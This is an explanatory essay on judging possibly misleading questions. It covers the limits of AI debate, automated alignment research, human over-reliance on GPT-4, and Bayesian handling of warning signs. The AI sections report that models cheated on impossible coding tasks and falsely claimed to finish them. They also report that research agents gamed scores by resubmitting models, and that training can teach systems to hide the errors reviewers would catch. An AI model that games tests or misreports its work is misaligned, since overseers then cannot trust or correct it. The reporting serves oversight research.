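The guarantee depends on whether μ describes the questions people ordinarily face or the questions skilled debaters end up asking them, which may be very different. Suppose people get 1% of a million ordinary questions wrong, which is 10,000 questions. If a debate leads to 1,000 questions that all come from those 10,000, the judge will get every one wrong, even though the assumption about ordinary questions is still true.

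The maximum error rate in debates depends on how much debating changes the mix of questions. If the error rate in ordinary life is ε, and no question is more than *k* times as common in debates, the error rate in debates is at most *k*ε. With an ε of 1%, the limit is 5% when *k* is 5, but when *k* is 100 it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Developers can learn the distribution of questions in debates by observing what their debaters ask. But they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong on questions drawn from it, which is harder to believe when the questions are strange.

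#### Can anyone measure ε?

Dai objected that nobody can measure ε by experiment for many important questions, because there are no correct answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that in some cases larger teams with more time and expertise give more accurate answers, and the gap between their answers and ordinary ones gives some idea of ε. Irving also suggested that developers could set ε as high as is practical, raising it until debates stop producing useful results and then lowering it a little.

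The first reply works for mistakes that extra effort removes. If the large team makes the same error as the single judge, the two will agree and ε will look small. The second reply, which Irving described as not amazing, finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate. The real rate may be higher or lower.

Dai raised another difficulty by analogy with a problem in computer science, though he wasn't sure how far the analogy applied. Any particular question depends on only a few human judgements. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether copies of an AI system have rights, and 50 human judgements out of a million bear on the question. With an ε of 1%, Bob may reject 10,000 judgements, so he can reject all 50 and win even if Alice is right. The debate would then support no answer. That is much safer than supporting a false one, but it could happen most often with the new philosophical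 questions on which people most need help.

### When AI systems do the alignment research

AI companies increasingly hope that AI systems will do much of the research on making their successors safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could fail even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. The research has to end in an overall judgement of how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Reaching that judgement requires tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly. For example, someone has to decide what a model's honesty in a test implies about its honesty when it has real power.

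In most sciences, later results expose misjudgements. A team deciding whether a powerful AI model is safe can't count on learning this way, because it may discover its mistake only after releasing the model, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

Human researchers also make undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find, partly because developers train the systems to produce work that people approve of. Suppose that 10% of a system's conclusions are wrong and that reviewers notice half of the errors. If training removes exactly the kinds of error that reviewers notice, only 5% of conclusions will be wrong, but the reviewers will catch none of them. The system's mistakes may also be unlike human ones. For instance, it might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. The system may also produce more work than people can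 check, or arguments that no person can follow.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is safe, but that all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is false, none of the ten is good evidence, so together they count for much less than ten independent studies would.

This is an argument about what could happen, and the evidence for it is indirect. The paper mentions that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they cover only cases that people caught, and the errors that reviewers miss are hard to count. The paper suggests practising on questions that only experts can check, so that the experts can provide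 an answer key.

### What judges do with an answer that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran an experiment of that kind. They gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and gave a new probability. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a third. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

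GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the list were right on 73% and those without it on 74%, a difference that could easily have been chance. So after about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted all of the model's answers. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, they became more confident in its answer after doing their research.

Some rise in confidence is reasonable when a search finds nothing wrong. Suppose an unbiased judge is 75% sure of the model's answer, and her research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Her confidence should rise to 80% if she finds no contradiction and fall to 33% if she finds one. Across all the wrong answers, her average confidence should therefore drop from 75% to about 66%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that people gave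 too much weight to anything that agreed with the model. They may instead have trusted the model too little at first and been catching up. But several wrote that they had accepted a wrong answer because nothing they found specifically contradicted it, which supports the first explanation.

The research was of some use, since people's confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right. The lists may have failed because they weren't very good. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

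Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a language model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less often right. People might have achieved the good overall result simply by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of yes/no questions and the model is right on 75% of the others. She would score 65% by guessing the rest and 82.5% by accepting the model's answers to them, without noticing any of its mistakes. If the questions became so hard that she knew none of the answers, her score would fall to the model's own.

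These results come from simple methods, an old model and non-expert judges, and the researchers didn't test a full debate with several rounds. They do show that people shouldn't rely on a method of checking AI systems until it has done better than simply accepting the model's answers.

### Alignment failures that researchers can measure

Automated research looks much better when results can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour for which tests already exist, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round a model's safeguards. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and saw the scores.

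A method's score on each test is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which gives a lower score to uneven results than an ordinary average does. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 43%, not 63%. They rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

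In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods reduced all ten alignment failures. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in most cases, in longer simulated conversations. The researchers compared them with ideas from 28 people who had each published on at least one of the failures. These people proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

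The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. The success on unseen tests is better evidence that the methods work.

Chen and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the argument about undetected errors. They picked these failures partly because a test chosen beforehand, rather than a person's general impression, decides whether a method works. People still had to choose the tests, and their choice mattered because methods the agents developed against a single test didn't carry over to others. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The researchers found these cases with an AI monitor, which may have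 missed others.

The agents would have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has thought of or measured. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures. Given what researchers knew about one generation of AI systems, the model would try to predict which new problems would appear in the next. Past generations would provide the answer key, at least for problems that somebody eventually noticed.

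## Deciding what to do with a suspect question

A warning sign raises the probability that a question is misleading, but it doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. The size of the increase depends on how often the same sign appears on ordinary questions.

### How much a warning should change belief

In Koriat's warning experiments, people flagged 45.45% of trick problems and 20.00% of ordinary ones. Suppose a person flags questions at those rates, and 100 of the 1,000 questions they meet are misleading. They would flag about 45 of the misleading questions and 180 of the 900 ordinary ones. Only 45 of the 225 flagged questions, or 20%, would be misleading, which is twice the 10% rate among all the questions.

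Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{misleading})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{ordinary})}=\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{45.45}{20.00}\approx 0.25$$

Odds of 0.25 to 1 are a probability of 20%. A flag on lines or shapes barely changes the probability.

| What people judged | Flagged if misleading | Flagged if ordinary | Chance of being misleading after a flag | Chance after no flag |
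|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick problems | 45.45% | 20.00% | 20% | 7% |
| Lines and shapes | 51.45% | 48.79% | 10.5% | 9.5% |

The starting figure of 10% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If a quiz writer has made half of her questions misleading, a flag raises the chance that a question is misleading from 50% to 69%, using the detection rates for trick problems. The detection rates are uncertain too. Those for trick problems come from one small experiment in which half the problems were tricky, and people who rarely meet such problems might flag fewer of them.

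### Warning signs with the same cause

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each flag questions at the trick-problem rates. If they judge independently, each flag multiplies the odds by 2.27. A starting probability of 10% rises to 20% after one flag, 36% after two and 57% after three.

But they may all be reacting to the same thing, such as wording that sounds like a riddle. The right multiplier for Ben's flag is how much more often he flags misleading questions than ordinary ones *among the questions Ann has already flagged*. If he flags 80% of each kind, the multiplier is one, and the probability stays at 20%.

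The same mistake is easy to make with the five checks. Toronto's cold winters lead most people to think it is north of Venice and to feel sure of it. Someone who notices both the climate cue and the confident agreement has found one cause and its effects. She would learn more from a sign that the cue can't explain, such as evidence that the person who chose the question wanted a surprising answer.

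### Lowering confidence

Someone who has to answer a suspect question and has no better answer should usually keep the one she has but be less confident in it. The reduction in confidence may be small. Koriat's participants solved about 30% of the trick problems and 85.5% of the others, so if 10% of problems were trick problems, they would be right about 80% of the time. If a flag doubles the chance of a trick problem to 20%, they would be right on about 74% of the flagged problems, assuming that within each kind of problem they flag the ones they can solve as often as the ones they can't. Such a flag should therefore lower confidence by only about six percentage points.

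People are often overconfident before a question is flagged as suspect, and writing down reasons can help. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked volunteers to answer ten general-knowledge questions normally and ten after listing every reason they could think of for and against each of the two possible answers. Among the 68 people with usable results, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 9.1 percentage points on the normal questions and by 2.8 points after they listed reasons. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, but that could have been chance.

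The listing questions always came second and took about three minutes each, so practice or effort might have explained the improvement. A second experiment tested a shorter version, in which people chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. The calibration error in the table is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

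| Reason written | People | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against it | 55 | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a reason against produced the only statistically significant improvement, which was in calibration. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 12 percentage points to about 9. The fall in overconfidence wasn't significant, and accuracy barely changed. People who wrote one reason of each kind reduced their calibration error by just as much, so the experiment is weak evidence that a reason against works better alone than with a reason in favour. It is better evidence that reasons in favour don't help, probably because people think of those anyway.

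Even a good list of objections has limited influence. In the first experiment, confidence correlated at 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer, and at about zero with the strength of the reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that listing objections makes people less confident in general, but that they still ignore the objections when deciding which answers to trust most.

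#### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a related remedy on people's judgements of new evidence and of other people's personalities. In one experiment, students with strong views on the death penalty read studies for and against its deterrent effect. Telling some of them to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had used the same methods but reached the opposite result, and this reduced the bias. The question gives people a specific comparison to make, so they don't have to find the unfairness on their own, as they do when told only to be fair.

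Later results are mixed. When lawyers wrote down reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, their predictions became no better calibrated. *‘Consider the Opposite’* (Van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues, 2020) studied whether feedback improves training in the technique, and found no difference between any of the conditions on new kinds of problem. This doesn't show that the technique fails when someone prompts people to use it.

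A person can also run out of objections because she doesn't know the relevant facts. *Known Unknowns* (2015) argues that confidence depends on how people treat missing evidence as well as how they weigh the evidence they have. Someone asked whether Toronto or Venice is farther north may be unable to think of a single reason to pick Venice, but she can still notice that she doesn't know either city's latitude.

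### Declining to answer

It makes sense to abstain when a wrong answer would cost much more than no answer. The scoring rule that takes off nine points for a wrong answer is one case of a more general rule, in which a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Someone whose answer has a probability *p* of being right should expect this score from giving it:

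$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The result is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a *t* of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and answering pays only above 75% confidence. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of two points for this case, which would put the threshold at 67%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses the correct figure.)

Under this rule, a person who is 80% sure should answer, and one whose confidence drops to 74% after a flag should abstain. But answering at 74% loses only a few hundredths of a point on average compared with abstaining. A weak warning changes the best decision only when confidence was already near the threshold, where the choice has little effect on the expected score.

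In ordinary life, failing to answer may also do harm. If it loses one point and a wrong answer still loses three, the threshold for answering drops from 75% to 50%. A pharmacist who can't read a prescription can easily phone the doctor, but a paramedic may have to act on a diagnosis she is only 60% sure of.

The rule also requires the reasoner to know *p*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) derives the same threshold and points out that the scoring gives a model a reason to abstain but does not make its confidence accurate. Inaccurate confidence is the difficulty with misleading questions, since someone who is 80% sure about Toronto will answer under a 75% rule and lose three points. If she has a record of similar questions, she should use her success rate on those instead of her feeling of confidence.

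Models don't necessarily follow a stated threshold even when their confidence is informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an openly available model from Google, abstained about half the time at 38.6% confidence when it had no stated threshold. That would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model weighted its own confidence only about two thirds as much as it should have, which made it somewhat too cautious. A user who wants a model to abstain below 75% confidence should therefore test whether it does.

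### Switching to the opposite answer

If a question has two possible answers, switching helps only when the original answer is more likely wrong than right. Believing that the question is probably misleading may not be enough to justify switching. In Koriat's second experiment, people were right on 72.46% of ordinary pairs of lines or shapes and 28.74% of misleading ones. At those rates, switching helps only if a pair has more than a 51% chance of being misleading.

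If only 10% of pairs are misleading, a flag on lines or shapes falls far short of that, and someone who switched every flagged answer would lower her accuracy from 68% to about 51%. Even in the experiment, where half the pairs were misleading, switching every flagged answer would have made almost no difference.

A record of failures is a much better reason to switch. Suppose a person draws 100 pairs of cities on opposite sides of the Atlantic at random and finds that the colder city is further south in 70. For another pair from the same group, she should guess that the warmer city is further north, with about 70% confidence. She shouldn't become certain just because she has found a flaw in her old method.

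When a question has more than two possible answers, one that is probably wrong may still be the best available. Someone who gives four answers probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% should choose the first if she has to choose one. Likewise, doubting a calculation of 30 days for the frog doesn't show that the answer is 29, so she still has to work out the right answer.

### Asking someone with a better record

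A person can defer to an adviser who does better on the kind of question in doubt. Suppose she is right on 60% of two-option questions of that kind and her adviser is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the adviser is right with probability

$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx 0.73$$

When they agree, the chance that they are right is about 86%, so it is worth writing down her own answer before asking.

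The philosopher Adam Elga's "equal weight view", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, generalizes this advice. When an adviser disagrees with you, the probability you assign to being right should be the one you would have estimated before thinking about the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. These can include how tired each person is and how absurd the other's answer seems. Despite the view's name, the two opinions needn't get equal weight. Here she should give her own answer a probability of 27%.

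The adviser's record has to come from questions of the same kind as the suspect one, as with Cooke's seed questions. An adviser who relies on the same misleading cue as the reasoner probably won't disagree with her.

### Paying for an experiment

Sometimes a person can buy the feedback she lacks. She should pay no more than the amount by which the information would improve her decision, on average. A warning sign can raise that amount from zero to a large sum.

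Suppose a baker is considering a new kind of oven that will gain her $10,000 if it suits her bread and lose her $10,000 if it doesn't. She is 90% sure it will suit her bread, so buying it is worth $8,000 on average. She could first pay for a trial that is right 80% of the time. But even if the trial went badly, she would be 69% sure that the oven suits her bread, and should still buy it. The trial can't change her decision, so it is worth nothing to her.

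Then she discovers that the manufacturer paid for all the enthusiastic reviews, and her confidence drops to 60%. Buying without a trial is now worth only $2,000. With a trial, her prospects look like this:

| Trial result | Chance of this result | Chance that the oven suits her | Best choice | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 56% | 86% | Buy | About $7,140 |
| Bad | 44% | 27% | Don't buy | $0 |

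Her average gain is 56% of $7,140, or $4,000, so the trial is worth up to $2,000. A perfect trial would be worth up to $4,000. A trial that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because a bad result would leave her at exactly 50%, where refusing the oven would make her no better off.

Feedback is worth more when it applies to many decisions. If she owns 20 bakeries and the oven would suit either all of them or none, the 80% trial is worth up to $40,000. For the same reason, the property company should be willing to pay a lawyer to read amended leases if it will use the results to decide how to handle hundreds of others.

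### The dispute over evidence of one's own unreliability

All of this advice assumes that people should trust their reasoning less when they learn they may be unreliable. Some philosophers think people needn't do this if their reasoning was in fact sound.

In the standard example, a pilot named Aisha is flying a small plane without a pressurised cabin. She works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and the evidence does strongly support her conclusion. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that height get such calculations right only half the time.

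*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) distinguishes this kind of evidence from ordinary news. Aisha's altitude suggests that she calculated badly, whereas a new weather forecast can make someone less confident of sunshine without suggesting that his earlier reasoning was bad. Christensen and others hold that Aisha should become much less confident that she has enough fuel, and that she must set her calculation aside when judging whether she is impaired. Otherwise she could argue that she must be immune to hypoxia because the gauges show she has enough fuel and she reached that conclusion.

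Defenders of "steadfast" or "right reasons" views reply that the altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. They argue that the pilot's readings still support the same conclusion, and that a rational person believes what her evidence supports. Thomas Kelly adds that the rival view makes rationality too easy. On that view, a pilot could botch the calculation, hear about the hypoxia, lower her confidence and count as fully rational. Christensen answers that her final opinion may be reasonable, but that someone who also did the calculation properly has been more rational overall.

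A third group would let Aisha stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence. Sophie Horowitz objects that after many such flights, Aisha could check each conclusion against her own confident belief, find that they always matched, and absurdly decide that hypoxia never affects her.

Suppose 100 pilots are in Aisha's position. Fifty have calculated correctly, fifty haven't, and all of them feel 99% sure. If the penalty is the squared difference between confidence and the truth, their average penalty is about 0.49. If they all drop to 50%, it is 0.25. The fifty who were right would have done better to stay at 99%, but none of the hundred can tell which group she is in. The advice "Stay confident if your reasoning was sound" is therefore useless, because the impaired pilots will think it applies to them too. The steadfast view may still be right about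 what the gauges support. But Aisha has to decide whether to head out over the Pacific, and Christensen's view is much better for that.

One difficulty for his view is that the rule can apply to itself. Suppose Sam accepts that evidence of his own unreliability should lower his confidence, and then learns that people who think about this rule are usually wrong about it. The rule seems to require him to doubt it, but if he abandons it, he loses his reason for the doubt. Elga would exempt such basic principles from doubt. Christensen would have Sam doubt the rule but keep following it, which means holding opinions he suspects are irrational. Neither answer is entirely satisfactory, and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio concludes from related problems that evidence of unreliability doesn't defeat sound reasoning at all.

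Aisha can more easily radio her readings to the ground and ask someone there to repeat the calculation. Her reason to doubt it is the risk of hypoxia, which doesn't affect someone at sea level.

### When doubt spreads to everything

A person who takes these warnings seriously could end up trusting nothing, since everyone makes mistakes and nobody can show that her memory or reasoning is reliable without relying on one or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen and Katia Vavova separate two rules that are easy to confuse. One requires us to give up a belief unless we have independent reason to trust ourselves about it, which leads to doubt about nearly everything. The other avoids this by requiring us to give up a belief only when we have independent reason to think we are mistaken. A poor record with cities on opposite sides of the Atlantic is a reason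 to doubt one's answer about Toronto, but the general possibility of error is not.

In some subjects, a person should still distrust her own sense that an argument is convincing. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, that is, of accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when they don't like it. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agreed at first and then decided that this would be a terrible idea for most people. He could easily out-argue someone with little education, whether or not he was right. He had been in the same position when he read unorthodox books about ancient history. Each seemed convincing, then the rebuttal seemed just as convincing, and then so did the reply to it. He decided to stop letting such arguments move him and to accept what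 most historians thought.

We can treat being convinced as another sign with a detection rate. Suppose a reader finds 90% of true theories in a field convincing and 80% of false ones, and that 1% of unorthodox theories there are true. If one of these unorthodox theories convinces her, she should raise its probability only from 1% to about 1.1%, so she can ignore the argument without first finding the flaw in it.

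This policy can also lead people to reject good arguments. A comfortable householder in 1800 could have dismissed the case against using boys to clean chimneys by saying that clever people can argue for anything. The policy is reasonable only when a person has evidence that false arguments convince her about as often as true ones. She can get some by reading the best authors on both sides of a question and seeing whether each persuades her in turn. She should also apply the policy to arguments for conclusions she likes, because ignoring only the unwelcome ones would protect her opinions from criticism.

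Acting on warnings takes time as well. At the trick-problem rates, a person who checks every flagged question in 1,000 will do 225 checks and find about 58 wrong answers. She would find about 45 by checking 225 questions at random, so the flags are worth using if she was going to check some answers anyway. But if each check takes an hour, she will spend nearly four hours on each error she finds, which makes sense when an error would be serious, as in a bridge design, but not for a pub quiz.
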